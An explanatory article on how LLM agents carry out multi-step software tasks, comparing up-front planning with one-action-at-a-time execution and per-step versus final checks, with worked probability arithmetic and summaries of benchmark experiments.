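# Checking Each Step or Planning Ahead: How LLM Agents Complete Multi-Step Software Tasks

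## What it means to plan first and to check each step

A large language model (LLM) is the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An LLM agent is an LLM that works towards a goal by sending actions to other software and reading the results. For example, an agent with access to a customer database can open a customer's record and correct the address, whereas a plain chatbot can only write about doing so. An action, which programmers also call a tool call, can be a click, a terminal command or a request to another program.

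Most useful jobs take several actions in a row, so the builder of an agent has to decide how much of the sequence the model works out in advance. With an up-front plan, the model writes down every step before it takes the first one. An agent that works one action at a time has no full plan and chooses each action after seeing the result of the last. The builder also has to decide whether anything tests that an action had its intended effect, which is a separate choice but easy to confuse with the first.

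### What an agent sees and does

A language model takes in text or images and produces text. The program around it, called the harness, gives the model a description of the software, runs the action the model specifies and returns the result. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together. Two agents with the same model and different harnesses can therefore behave quite differently, and most of the designs below differ only in the harness.

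*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard formal description. At step t the agent receives an observation oₜ and chooses an action aₜ based on its context, cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), which is everything it has seen and done so far. The content of an observation depends on the software. The web agents in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (Shahnovsky and Dror, 2026) read each page as an accessibility tree, a stripped-down list of its links, buttons and text fields, and respond by clicking, typing or scrolling. In OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use*, the harness runs the model's clicks and keystrokes, then sends back a new screenshot so the model can see what changed.

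The state of the software is its condition at a given moment (its files, records, open windows and settings). An agent sees only the part of the state that the harness sends it.

### One task, two designs

Suppose a customer, Rosa Lindqvist, has moved house and sent in a signed form. An employee tells an agent to correct her address, file the form and confirm the change to her. The job takes about six actions:

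1. Search the customer database for her name.
2. Open the record that the search returns.
3. Save the new street, town and postcode.
4. Attach the scanned form to the record.
5. Send a confirmation email, which a template fills in with the address on record.
6. Mark the request as closed.

In the third action, the agent mistakenly types the postcode with a space in the middle, which this database doesn't accept. The database saves the new street and town but keeps the old postcode, and returns the message "Record saved".

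That is a silent failure, in which an action reports success, or raises no error, but leaves the wrong state. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, separates it from a clean failure, where the software refuses the action and the agent knows it. In his example, an agent replaces lines 40 to 52 of a file that has since shifted by one line, overwrites the wrong lines and gets a success message. When he shifted files by one line in tests, edits that gave their location by line number silently corrupted 99.1% of the files. Edits that quoted the exact code to be replaced silently corrupted none, as long as the editing tool refused ambiguous matches. Business software can also fail silently. *ToolGate* (2026) describes services that return a success code with an empty list of results.

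On the address task, the plan-first agent writes all six steps before it touches the database. It does not yet know the record's number, so the plan needs a placeholder. *ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) uses this kind of placeholder, giving each step a numbered slot for its result that later steps can refer to. The harness then runs the steps in order. Step 3 returns "Record saved", but nothing reads that message, and the harness continues with steps 4, 5 and 6. Lindqvist gets an email confirming her new street with her old postcode, and the request closes.

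The agent that takes one action at a time does read "Record saved". A successful save shows the same message, so the agent attaches the form, sends the email and closes the request, reaching the same end state.

The second design, in which the agent takes one action at a time, helps when a failure produces an error message. If the database had returned "invalid postcode", the agent would have had the message in its context and could have tried again without the space, while a fixed plan would have either stopped or continued regardless. Looking at every result may also help the agent notice a mistake that produced no error. If the result of action 5 includes a copy of the email, the model may spot the wrong postcode, though the email will already have been sent.

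### Seeing a result and checking it

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) distinguishes the response channel, which carries what the agent sees, from the effect channel, which is what actually happened on the server. The message "Record saved" belongs to the response channel and the old postcode to the effect channel, so an agent that reads every response can still miss the old postcode.

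When an agent operates a desktop, the responses to its actions can contain even less information. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for letting Claude operate a computer, allows the harness to answer a click with only "OK", and the model learns what the click did from a screenshot. The same page warns developers that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking.

A step check tests whether one action had the intended effect, and it is separate from the choice of action. For action 3, it would read the record back and compare all three fields with the form. Programmers call the condition that should hold after an action its postcondition, and an incomplete postcondition can miss errors. In an invoice task described by Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues, a check that tests only whether the invoice row exists will pass a row with the wrong amount, so their check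 also tests the invoice number and amount. Their check only reads data, so repeating it does no harm. It can return true, false or unknown, with unknown covering systems in which a change takes a moment to become visible.

It also matters when the check runs. In the procedure that Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues set out, the check runs only after an ambiguous reply such as a timeout, and a plain success is accepted without a check. This keeps the agent from repeating an action that had already worked, but it would miss the error with Lindqvist's postcode.

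Agents also differ in how much checking the harness enforces. Four arrangements recur in the research:

| Arrangement | What must pass before the agent goes on | What happens in the address task |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only checking | Nothing. The instructions tell the model to be careful or to check its work | The model may reread the record after action 3, or may accept "Record saved" |
| First-step checking | The outcome of action 1 | The search found the right customer, so the check passes and the error at action 3 goes unnoticed |
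| Per-step checking | The outcome of every action | The check on action 3 fails, and the agent can fix the postcode before the email goes out |
| Final check | Nothing until the end, then the finished result | The check finds the old postcode after the email has gone |

Anthropic's page gives a typical example of prompt-only checking. It suggests telling Claude to take a screenshot after each step, state in one sentence whether the step succeeded, and move on only once it has. A model that obeyed this every time would be doing something close to per-step checking, but nothing in the harness stops a model from skipping the screenshot or drawing the wrong conclusion from it.

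When a check fails, the agent can fix the error in place, for example by correcting the postcode. It can also roll back, which means undoing the failed action and trying another, or replan, which means writing a new plan because the state differs from what the old plan assumed. An agent can undo a database entry but not a sent email, so there is good reason to check an email before sending it.

Checks can also be wrong. The detection rate is the share of real errors that a check flags, and the repair rate is the share of those flagged errors that the agent then corrects. A false alarm occurs when a check rejects an action or result that was fine.

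### When a check can run, and who can do it

A check can run before an action, after it, or at the end of the task. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) sort 38 studies in much the same way, but they look at whether agents obey safety rules rather than whether an action worked.

Checking beforehand means testing an action's preconditions, the things that must already be true for it to work. *StateMirror* (2026) does this for coding agents. It treats each action as carrying a set of assumptions, such as that a certain file exists or that the right software package is available, and tests each one in the real workspace. If any assumption is false, it classes the action as a hallucinated tool call. Althoubi argues for checking at this point because later safeguards can miss a silent failure. A test passes if it happens not to cover the damaged lines, and a human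 cannot review every action of a fast agent. Such a check sometimes refuses a valid action, but he thinks this is acceptable because the agent can recover from a refusal. His check tests whether an action can run as written, not whether the change is the right one. In the address task, a check before action 3 would catch the stray space only if a programmer had known the database's rule about postcodes and written it into the check.

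A check after the action doesn't require such foresight. It compares the record with the form and finds the discrepancy whatever its cause. However, the wrong state exists briefly before the check finds it, and for some actions even a brief error is unacceptable.

A final check covers the whole result, so it can catch faults that don't belong to any single step. Anthropic publishes an example in which one model writes a research brief and a separate grader fetches every source the brief cites, looks for the quoted words on the page and scores the brief against a seven-item checklist. The grader flags a press release used in place of a company's annual report, and the writer goes back for the right document. Checking at the end works well for a document because a draft does no damage before it is graded.

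Ordinary code, a second model, or the model that took the action can check each step. Code is fast and cheap to run and gives the same answer every time, but somebody has to define a correct result for each kind of action, and rigid rules can reject a good result that takes an unexpected form. A second model can judge things no simple rule captures, such as whether an email answers the customer's question, but it costs more to run and its verdicts vary from run to run. Having the model review its own action is the easiest option to set up, but it has the most obvious weakness, since whatever misled the model the first time is still in its context. Althoubi goes further and says that a model cannot reliably catch its own mistakes by introspection, though he assumes this and does not test it.

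### From a fixed plan to a check that must pass

Real agents range between the two extremes. At one end, the harness runs a fixed plan without checking the results. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) call this a predefined plan in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes executors for such plans that range from a simple loop through the list to a full agent for every step. A full agent can adapt within a step while the overall plan stays fixed.

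Anthropic's computer tool lets Claude combine the two approaches on a small scale. Claude can return a short batch of actions, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot, which the harness runs in order. If one fails, the harness skips the rest and reports which ones ran, and Claude replans. The harness stops only for reported failures, so it continues after a click that lands on the wrong field but returns "OK".

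Some agents keep a plan in the prompt while they continue to read new pages. Shahnovsky and Dror built one that they call "Full-Plan-in-Advance". Their model writes a numbered plan from the first page, and the harness repeats that plan at every step alongside the current page, which should keep the agent from losing track of its goal. Despite the name, the agent still picks each action after seeing the new page. Shahnovsky and Dror knew of no established web agent that followed a plan strictly.

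Oota and colleagues measured how closely agents follow a plan in the prompt. They had three models write a plan, then passed the plan to an ordinary loop that takes one action at a time. They counted a plan as kept if every step they could score appeared in the declared order, with extra actions allowed in between. For one of the models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 25% of runs kept the plan on SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software), 27% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text game), 45% on Mind2Web and 68% on WebArena (both web browsing). Longer plans were kept less often. On Mind2Web, the rate was 39% for plans of four or five steps and 6% for plans of more than ten. A departure from the plan isn't necessarily an error, since the agent may have seen something the plan did not foresee. But at these rates, knowing that an agent had a plan tells us rather little about what it did. In a stricter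 approach, which Oota and colleagues call sequential planning, the agent carries out one step, observes the outcome and revises the remaining steps where necessary.

The agent that trusted the message "Record saved" had no plan and no separate check. An agent at the other extreme from a fixed plan takes one action at a time and may not continue until that action passes a check. A harness can combine planning and checking freely, so it can also run a full plan and check every step.

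### Where the designs come from

Combining planning with step-by-step checking predates language models by half a century. At the Stanford Research Institute around 1970, a program called STRIPS wrote plans for a wheeled robot that pushed boxes between rooms, and a second program, PLANEX1, supervised their execution. Fikes (1971) explains in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* that every action came with a formal description of its preconditions and expected effects. From these, PLANEX1 computed, for each point in the plan, the smallest set of facts that had to hold for the remaining steps to succeed. Before each move, it looked for the latest point whose facts were all true and resumed from there. If it found none, it called STRIPS for a new plan.

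Fikes traces a six-step plan for pushing three boxes together, carried out by a robot whose map is wrong in several places. When the robot bumps into a box it did not know about, PLANEX1, the program supervising the plan, runs the same step again by another route. When the robot finds that two of the boxes are already side by side, PLANEX1 skips the step that would have joined them. A door the map shows as open turns out to be shut, which forces a new plan through two other doors. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) lists the questions such a supervisor must be able to answer at every step, starting with whether the plan so far has produced the expected results.

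PLANEX1 could answer that question because someone had written out the effects of every action in logic. An LLM's plan is usually a list of sentences without such a description, which is largely why checking each step is a research problem again.

Most agents that take one action at a time follow ReAct, a method Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022. The language model alternates between thoughts and actions. A thought is text that adds to the model's context but changes nothing outside it. It can break the goal into parts, note progress, or adjust the plan after an unexpected result. An action goes to the software and brings back an observation. With one or two worked examples in the prompt, ReAct beat systems trained by imitation or trial and error by 34 percentage points on ALFWorld and by 10 on a shopping site. Yao and colleagues also examined 50 failed answers each from ReAct and from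 a version that only reasoned, on questions that require combining several Wikipedia articles. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the reasoning-only failures and none of ReAct's. ReAct's characteristic failure was getting stuck repeating the same thought and action.

Later work disputes why ReAct succeeds. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the gains on tasks like ALFWorld to how closely the examples in the prompt resemble the task, not to interleaving thoughts with actions. It does not dispute the simpler idea that an agent should see the result of one action before choosing the next.

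A year later, ReWOO instead wrote the whole plan before seeing any tool results, to reduce cost. A ReAct-style agent resends its entire history to the model at every step, so the total text the model must read grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Xu and colleagues report that ReWOO processed 64% less text than ReAct on average over six sets of questions, with accuracy 4.4 points higher, using the GPT-3.5 model of the time. The tools in these question-answering tasks looked things up or calculated, so a failed search left a gap in the evidence rather than an error in a database, such as a wrong postcode.

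### How researchers measure success

The usual measure is the success rate, the share of tasks the agent completes, which depends on how completion is judged. Anthropic's guide to evaluations distinguishes the transcript, the record of everything the agent said and did, from the outcome, the final state of the software. An agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on working copies of websites, checks the underlying data for tasks that change something on the site.

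The score is normally all or nothing. Shahnovsky and Dror complain that an agent fails if it finds only four of the five reviews it has to list. An agent that got everything right except one postcode would also fail. Sometimes the grading is flawed. Anthropic reports that its Opus 4.5 model failed a flight-booking task under the test's definition of success because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better.

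An agent's results also vary from run to run, so careful studies give each task several trials. The average result gives the chance of success on one attempt. A business may care more about consistency. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time has only a 42% chance of getting the same task right three times in a row. Success rates multiply in the same way across the steps within a task, so small error rates matter much more in long tasks.

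An ablation removes one component of a system and measures the change, to show how much that component contributes. Yao and colleagues tested ReAct without its thoughts, and separately without its actions and observations. On a fact-checking test, the full method scored 60.9%, compared with 58.9% without thoughts and 56.3% without actions and observations. On the Wikipedia questions, removing actions and observations raised the score slightly, from 27.4% to 29.4%, so a component's value can depend on the task.

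Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues did the same for checking, using a simulated customer database with deliberate faults and a small Google model, Gemini Flash-Lite. An agent that retried after an error without checking completed about 58% of its runs. One that checked the record first and never retried completed about 80%. The full design, which checked and then retried if the action had not gone through, completed about 72%. Most of the gain seems to come from the check. Whether checking alone beats the full design is much less certain, since all three figures come from one kind of task at one fault level.

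## How errors add up over many steps, and what a check can recover

Correcting Rosa Lindqvist's address took six steps. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and the steps don't affect one another, it gets all six right about 74% of the time (0.95 to the sixth power). On a 20-step task, the same agent succeeds about 36% of the time. That drop is the usual argument for checking every step, and simple arithmetic shows when the argument works. The rates in the worked examples are illustrative round numbers, not measurements.

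### The compounding formula

If a task has n steps that each succeed independently with probability p, and every step has to be right, the task succeeds with probability pⁿ. For p = 0.95 and n = 20, that is 0.358.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the task length at which the chance of success falls to a given level s, which is ln(s)/ln(p). An agent's chance of success drops below 50% at step 14 if p = 0.95 and at step 69 if p = 0.99, so a small gain in step accuracy allows a much longer task.

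To have an even chance of completing a million steps without an error, an agent can make only about one error per 1.4 million steps on average. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved a Towers of Hanoi puzzle of this length by treating each move separately and checking it with a vote among several answers.

### What a check recovers

A check rescues a wrong step only if it flags the error and the agent then fixes it. With a detection rate d and a repair rate r, that happens to a share dr of the wrong steps, so a step now succeeds with probability

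p + (1 − p)dr.

If d = 0.6 and r = 0.5, the check corrects 30% of errors and raises the probability that a step succeeds from 0.95 to 0.965. If the agent checks only the first of its 20 steps, the task succeeds with probability 0.965 × 0.95¹⁹ = 0.364, only slightly better than 0.358 with no checks. If it checks every step, the probability is 0.965²⁰ = 0.490.

Since d and r enter only as a product, a good detector helps little if the agent can't fix the errors it finds. If the agent repairs one flagged error in ten, raising the detection rate from 60% to 90% lifts task success only from 38% to 39%. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) found that better detection of faulty reasoning did not improve accuracy in the model it studied, because a retry rarely fixed the fault. Some apparent repairs are just luck on a second attempt. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), simply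 rerunning flagged episodes from a checkpoint recovered 16% of them.

First-step checking looks better if the first step is unusually risky, for example because the agent must pick the right customer out of several with the same name. Suppose the first step succeeds 60% of the time and each of the other 19 still succeeds 95% of the time. Without checks, the task succeeds with probability 0.226. Checking only the first step raises this to 0.272, and checking every step raises it to 0.366. The first-step check adds 4.5 percentage points, about eleven times as much as the average check on a later step. Checking all 19 later steps but not the first would add more in total, 7.8 points.

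If checks take a lot of time or compute, it makes sense to use them on the steps where errors are likely or do the most damage. *Sherlock* (2025) looks for those steps by injecting faults into different parts of a workflow to test how vulnerable each part is.

### What false alarms cost

So far the check has never flagged a correct step. Let f be the share of correct steps that it flags, and b the share of those that the needless repair then spoils. A correct step now survives with probability 1 − fb, and step success becomes

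p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)dr.

The check neither helps nor hurts when it spoils as many correct steps as it fixes wrong ones, which happens when pfb = (1 − p)dr. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) derives the same condition for a commercial agent.

With f = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the left side is 0.019 and the right side 0.015, so the check does harm. Step success falls to 0.946 and whole-task success to 0.33, below the 0.358 for no checking. The check catches 60% of errors and flags only 10% of correct steps, but a 20-step run contains on average 19 correct steps and one wrong one, so the check fixes 0.3 wrong steps per run and spoils 0.38 correct ones. It would help only if it flagged fewer than 7.9% of correct steps. A more reliable agent needs a more precise check, and with p = 0.99 the limit is 1.5%.

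*Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same trade-off to decide when an agent should stop revising an answer. If a repair fixes a wrong answer with probability α and breaks a right one with probability β, another round helps only while the chance that the answer is already right is below α/(α + β). In the check above, dr corresponds to α and fb to β, so the threshold is 0.3/0.32, or about 94%, and another round would not help an agent that is already right 95% of the time. The thresholds measured in the paper ranged from 29% to 95%, mostly for small models and often in deliberate stress tests, so no fixed number of repair rounds is safe in every setting.

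In business software, a lost reply can act as a false alarm. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite a benchmark in which naive retries after a lost confirmation duplicated the action in 53% of trials. The formula leaves out the damage a repair can do even when the alarm is genuine. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) told coding agents whenever a submission had failed. Every model completed 8 to 16 points more of its work, but the rate at which agents broke previously working things also rose by 3 to 9 points.

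False alarms also accumulate. If steps are independent, a check that flags 10% of correct steps will raise at least one alarm in 88% of flawless 20-step runs. If an alarm stops the run, most good runs stop. To keep the share of flawless runs with an alarm at 10%, the check could flag only about 0.5% of correct steps. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the false-alarm rate over a whole run, as the chance that the check ever flags a run that would have succeeded. It takes the worst score each successful run received at any step, then sets the alarm threshold so that only a small, specified share of those runs would trigger an alarm.

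### Checking once at the end

A final check has one chance to find a problem and one chance to raise a false alarm. Suppose it catches a bad result 60% of the time, and the agent then fixes the whole result half the time. The probability of success is 0.358 + 0.642 × 0.3 = 0.551, which is higher than with a check at every step because one successful repair fixes the errors from all the steps.

The assumption that one repair will do is plausible for a document that the agent can rewrite, but less plausible for a set of database records, where each wrong entry needs its own correction. If the final check has to find and fix every error separately, each wrong step again has a 30% chance of rescue, and the result is 0.490, the same as for per-step checking. In the worked example, 41% of failed runs contain more than one error. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of real agent systems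 and found that 34 had a second, independent fault that also contributed to the failure, so the assumption is often wrong.

| Checking | Equal steps, no false alarms | First step succeeds only 60% of the time | Equal steps, with false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.358 | 0.226 | 0.358 |
| First step only | 0.364 | 0.272 | 0.357 |
| Every step | 0.490 | 0.366 | 0.329 |
| At the end, one repair fixes everything | 0.551 | 0.458 | 0.544 |
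| At the end, each error repaired separately | 0.490 | 0.366 | 0.329 |

Per-step checking therefore has no automatic advantage over a final check. It does better only if errors are easier to find or undo early on, or if later actions cannot be reversed. To match the 0.551 success probability of the final check with one repair, a step check would have to fix 41% of errors instead of 30%. That may well be realistic right after an error, when the agent has one record to compare with one form. However, *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) found that agents working at a command line could still improve their solutions substantially after finishing a first version.

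Irreversible actions favor per-step checking more clearly. Suppose the agent emails the results of its first ten steps to a customer before continuing. A final check can no longer fix an error in those steps, so the success rate with only a final check falls from 0.551 to 0.431, below the 0.490 for checking every step. With these numbers, per-step checking succeeds more often whenever the email depends on five or more earlier steps. The most efficient arrangement may be a single thorough check just before the email is sent.

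### When a plan pays

The same arithmetic works for an up-front plan. Suppose a good plan raises step success from 0.95 to 0.97, because the agent has fewer decisions to make along the way. Over 20 steps, that lifts the chance of success from 0.358 to 0.544, slightly more than checking every step did. But the plan may be wrong. If a wrong plan always sinks the task, planning pays only when the plan is right more often than

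0.95²⁰ / 0.97²⁰ = 0.66,

or about 66% of the time.

The break-even point falls as tasks get longer, from 88% for a six-step task to 35% for a 50-step one, because the plan can improve more steps. But a longer plan also has more lines that can be wrong. If each line is right or wrong independently, each has to be right more than 97.9% of the time (0.95/0.97), whatever the length of the task.

The plan needs to be right only 49% of the time, instead of 66%, if the agent notices when the plan is wrong and then recovers half of its usual success rate. If the agent already checks every step, the plan needs to be right 75% of the time, because the checks have removed some of the errors that the plan would have prevented. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) models mathematically what an agent should do once its plan breaks. In that model, patching the plan beats writing a new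 one in a wider range of cases as the plan gets larger.

Models can make mistakes even when carrying out a perfect plan. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to words. At each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or knowledge from training, and all but the smallest model got the first turn right almost every time. Yet the accuracy of the best model in that test, Qwen3-32B answering without a reasoning phase, fell below 50% within 15 turns.

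### How far the assumptions hold

The formula pⁿ assumes that steps are independent and equally likely to succeed, and that an agent never recovers from an error by itself. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) gives some support for the formula's general shape. It analysed 10,664 runs and found that success fell geometrically with task length, though the rate of decline depended almost as much on the kind of task as on the model. The decline was steepest on a cipher task, in which one wrong edit invalidated every later step, as the formula assumes for all tasks.

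On some other tasks, models succeed more often than the formula predicts. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models complete chains of up to 20 dependent subtasks by sending requests to simulated business software. It also measured how often each model completed the subtasks separately, to test the formula directly. GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of single subtasks, which predicts 35% success on a chain of 20, but it achieved 72.7%. Across all the models, excluding two chains that none could complete, the formula predicted 41.4% and the models achieved 74.4%.

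Part of this gap comes from the grading. A chain passes if its final answer and the earlier results it depends on are right, so some mistakes don't make it fail. Wan and colleagues attribute the rest of the gap to correlation, since a model that handles the early part of a simulated world well tends to handle the later parts well too. A check on each step would also have missed most of the failures. In 77% of the failed runs on the solvable 20-subtask chains, the software ended up in the right state but the agent then reported the wrong answer. Nearly all of these runs came from two of the simulated worlds, so the share may not carry over to other tasks.

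A mix of easy and hard tasks is enough to produce a gap like this. Suppose that steps succeed 99% of the time in half of all tasks and 91% of the time in the other half. The average is still 95%, but the average success rate over 20 steps is 0.485, not 0.358. The error rate among runs with no earlier errors also seems to fall, from 5% at the first step to 2.3% at the twentieth, because most of the runs left by then are on easy tasks. The check with false alarms from the earlier example would help on the hard tasks, raising success from 0.152 to 0.184, but hurt on the easy ones, cutting it from 0.818 to 0.581.

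This makes it hard to tell whether agents become more reliable as a task goes on. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord suggested that the risk of failure stays constant over time, so that doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. He has since concluded that the risk declines. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that comparing tasks of different lengths cannot distinguish a real decline from a mix of easy and hard tasks. The exact version of the formula avoids the problem by multiplying each step's chance of success given that all earlier steps succeeded. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this holds however the steps depend on one another, whereas multiplying their separate success rates is only an approximation.

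One error can also make the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues planted wrong answers in a model's record of its earlier turns, and the more they planted, the worse the model did at turn 100. Larger models had the same weakness, but Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Lee (*Capable but Unreliable*, 2026) compared successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task. Each tool call that strayed from the path shared by successful runs made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to stray.

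Suppose that after one uncorrected error, later steps fail 25% of the time instead of 5%. This doesn't change the success rate of an unchecked agent on a task where any error is fatal, because the run has already failed. But if a final check has to fix each error separately, the probability of success with that check drops from 0.490 to 0.399. With per-step checking it stays at 0.490, because the check either repairs the first error before others follow or loses the run anyway. Of all the departures from the simple formula, this one gives the strongest reason to check early.

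Agents also sometimes correct their own mistakes. Wang and colleagues illustrate how much this can matter with a 100-step run in which each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance per step of becoming permanent. Without recovery, 5% of runs end with no uncorrected errors, compared with 58% if the agent has a 25% chance of recovering at each step.

A check helps less if it catches errors the agent would have fixed itself. Suppose the 20-step agent fixes 20% of its own errors, which gives it a success rate of 0.442 without checks. A check that fixes 30% of the remaining errors raises this to 0.567. But if the check fixes 30% of all errors, including the 20% the agent would have fixed anyway, the success rate is only 0.490, and the gain shrinks from 12 points to 5. An independent check therefore helps more than a second look by the same model, even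 if both detect errors at the same rate.

How often real agents recover is harder to establish. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs. Something flagged a problem in 29 of them, and no response fully undid the damage. But because they studied only failures, their sample would mostly have left out runs in which the agent repaired its error.

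## Experiments that compare a full plan with one action at a time

Whether an up-front plan helps depends on how often the plan is right, which can't be calculated from arithmetic alone. Researchers have tried to measure the effect directly by running the same model on the same tasks, once with a full plan and once choosing one action at a time. They have tested websites, puzzles, database lookups, program repair and document editing, and neither design does better on all of them. The full plan does clearly better on puzzles with fixed rules. On websites the results are close and vary with the model. On lookups the two designs are about equally accurate, but the full plan costs much less to run.

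### A tie on 812 web tasks

Shahnovsky and Dror tested OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini model on all 812 tasks in WebArena, the benchmark that uses working copies of websites. The agent that chose one action at a time completed 38.41% of the tasks, and the agent with a full plan completed 36.29%, a difference of about 17 tasks.

Each of those rates has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, so the difference between them has a standard error of about 2.4 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 points in favour of one action at a time to about 3 points in favour of the plan. This treats the two sets of results as independent, but both agents attempted the same tasks, so a test that pairs the results by task would be more sensitive. Even in that test, the gap would be significant only if the agents had different outcomes on fewer than about 75 tasks, whereas two unrelated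 agents with these success rates would differ on about 380. Both agents also ran at temperature 1.0, which leaves a lot of randomness in a model's choices. The 2-point gap is therefore no evidence that either design is better.

The planning agent still chose each action after reading the current page, so the two agents differed mainly in whether the prompt contained a plan. The experiment also didn't test an agent that had to follow its plan exactly, whatever the page showed. Such an agent might have done much worse.

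Shahnovsky and Dror completed 794 of the tasks themselves and recorded every step, so that they could examine how the agents worked as well as whether they succeeded. They then scored the agents on five measures, using an LLM to judge whether two steps meant the same thing. Higher scores are better on all five.

| Measure | What it counts | One action at a time | Full plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step success | Share of the human's steps that the agent also took | 0.82 | 0.58 |
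| Element accuracy | Share of steps where the action the agent announced is the one that ran | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Repetitiveness | Share of actions that do not repeat the previous one | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Recovery | Share of departures from the human's route after which the agent got back to it | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Partial success | Share of the required items in the final answer, on tasks that ask for several | 0.22 | 0.12 |

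The planning agent was better at carrying out the actions it announced. Agents sometimes named the right button but wrote the command in a format the harness couldn't run, which lowers element accuracy. But the actions the planning agent executed correctly were less often the ones a person would have taken.

One task, finding how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport, shows why. The human saw that the directions form was not set to walking and chose the "foot" option before pressing "Go". The agent's plan had no step for changing the travel mode between typing the two addresses and pressing "Go".

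Step success is an imperfect measure because a route that differs from the human's isn't necessarily wrong. Even on the tasks it completed, the planning agent matched only 63% of the human's steps, compared with 89% for the agent without a plan. But the planning agent also took longer, averaging 20.2 steps per task against 15.0 for the other agent and 7.9 for the humans. The five measures suggest that the plan made individual actions slightly cleaner but the route worse, which success rates alone would not have shown.

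### Planning offline and acting online

A failure on a website can come from a bad plan or from a quirk of the page, and the success rate does not distinguish them. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by giving each task a formal model hidden from the LLM, which sees only a description in ordinary English. The model lists the preconditions and effects of every action, as STRIPS did for its robot, so a program can check whether each action is allowed and whether the goal has been reached.

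The 50 tasks involve stacking blocks, moving balls between rooms, delivering parcels, assigning web traffic to servers and finding beds for hospital patients. Ten are impossible, and the shortest solutions to the other 40 range from 2 to 63 actions.

In the offline version, the LLM reads the description and either returns a complete plan or declares the task unsolvable. It never interacts with the simulated world, and a program checks the plan afterwards. In the online version, an agent makes calls to the simulated world. Some calls only inspect the world, for example by asking for its current state. Others change it and return only an acknowledgement. If the agent tries an action whose preconditions don't hold, the run fails. Likewise, one illegal action in an offline plan makes the whole plan invalid.

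In principle, the online version is never harder than the offline one, because an online agent can do whatever an offline planner does. It can make four inspection calls to get everything in the written description, write the same plan, carry out the actions in order and submit the result. The simulated world is deterministic, so a plan that passes the offline check also works when the agent executes it. On a task whose shortest solution is 10 actions, this approach can take as few as 15 calls (4 to read the task, 10 to act and 1 to submit) out of a budget of 30. If a model does worse online than offline, the cause must therefore lie in how the agent works, not in the environment.

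All four models did worse online. The table gives the share of the 40 solvable tasks that each model completed. The chain-of-thought column shows results with a prompt that asks the model to reason in writing before it gives its plan.

| Model | Full plan, direct prompt | Full plan, chain of thought | One action at a time (ReAct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.5% | 27.5% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 77.5% | 40.0% |
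| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 22.5% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0% | 62.5% | 32.5% |

The main comparison is between the best of six offline prompts, at 77.5%, and the best of three online agents, at 40%. This slightly favors the offline side, because its best was picked from more candidates. But the simplest offline prompt beat the ReAct agent for every model, by 35% to 23% overall. Online runs also cost more, averaging 3.1 cents against 0.7 cents for offline runs.

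The online agents asked for the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, and in 58% of the runs that included any action they never asked for it. Since an action returned only an acknowledgement, an agent that didn't ask learned almost nothing new as it went along, and so lost the main benefit of working one action at a time. An illegal action ended about two-thirds of the runs on solvable tasks, and in most of those cases checking the state would have exposed the problem.

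That explains why the online agents gained nothing from being online, but not why they did worse than offline planners, which cannot look at the state either. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suspect that the agents committed to single actions before working out a whole plan. They didn't test this directly, but they did add a critic, a separate call to the same model that reviewed each proposed action before it ran. The critic saw only what the agent had already seen and couldn't inspect the state. With the critic, illegal actions ended 66% of runs instead of 67%, and the share of runs that used up their call budget rose from 0.6% to 15%.

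The rules of this test put agents that take one action at a time at a disadvantage, because the first illegal action ended the attempt. In most software, the agent could read an error message and try again. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues acknowledge that reporting such errors instead would favour these agents. They also ran each configuration only once and deliberately left out models trained to reason at length before answering. The strongest current models reason that way, so the gap may be a different size for them.

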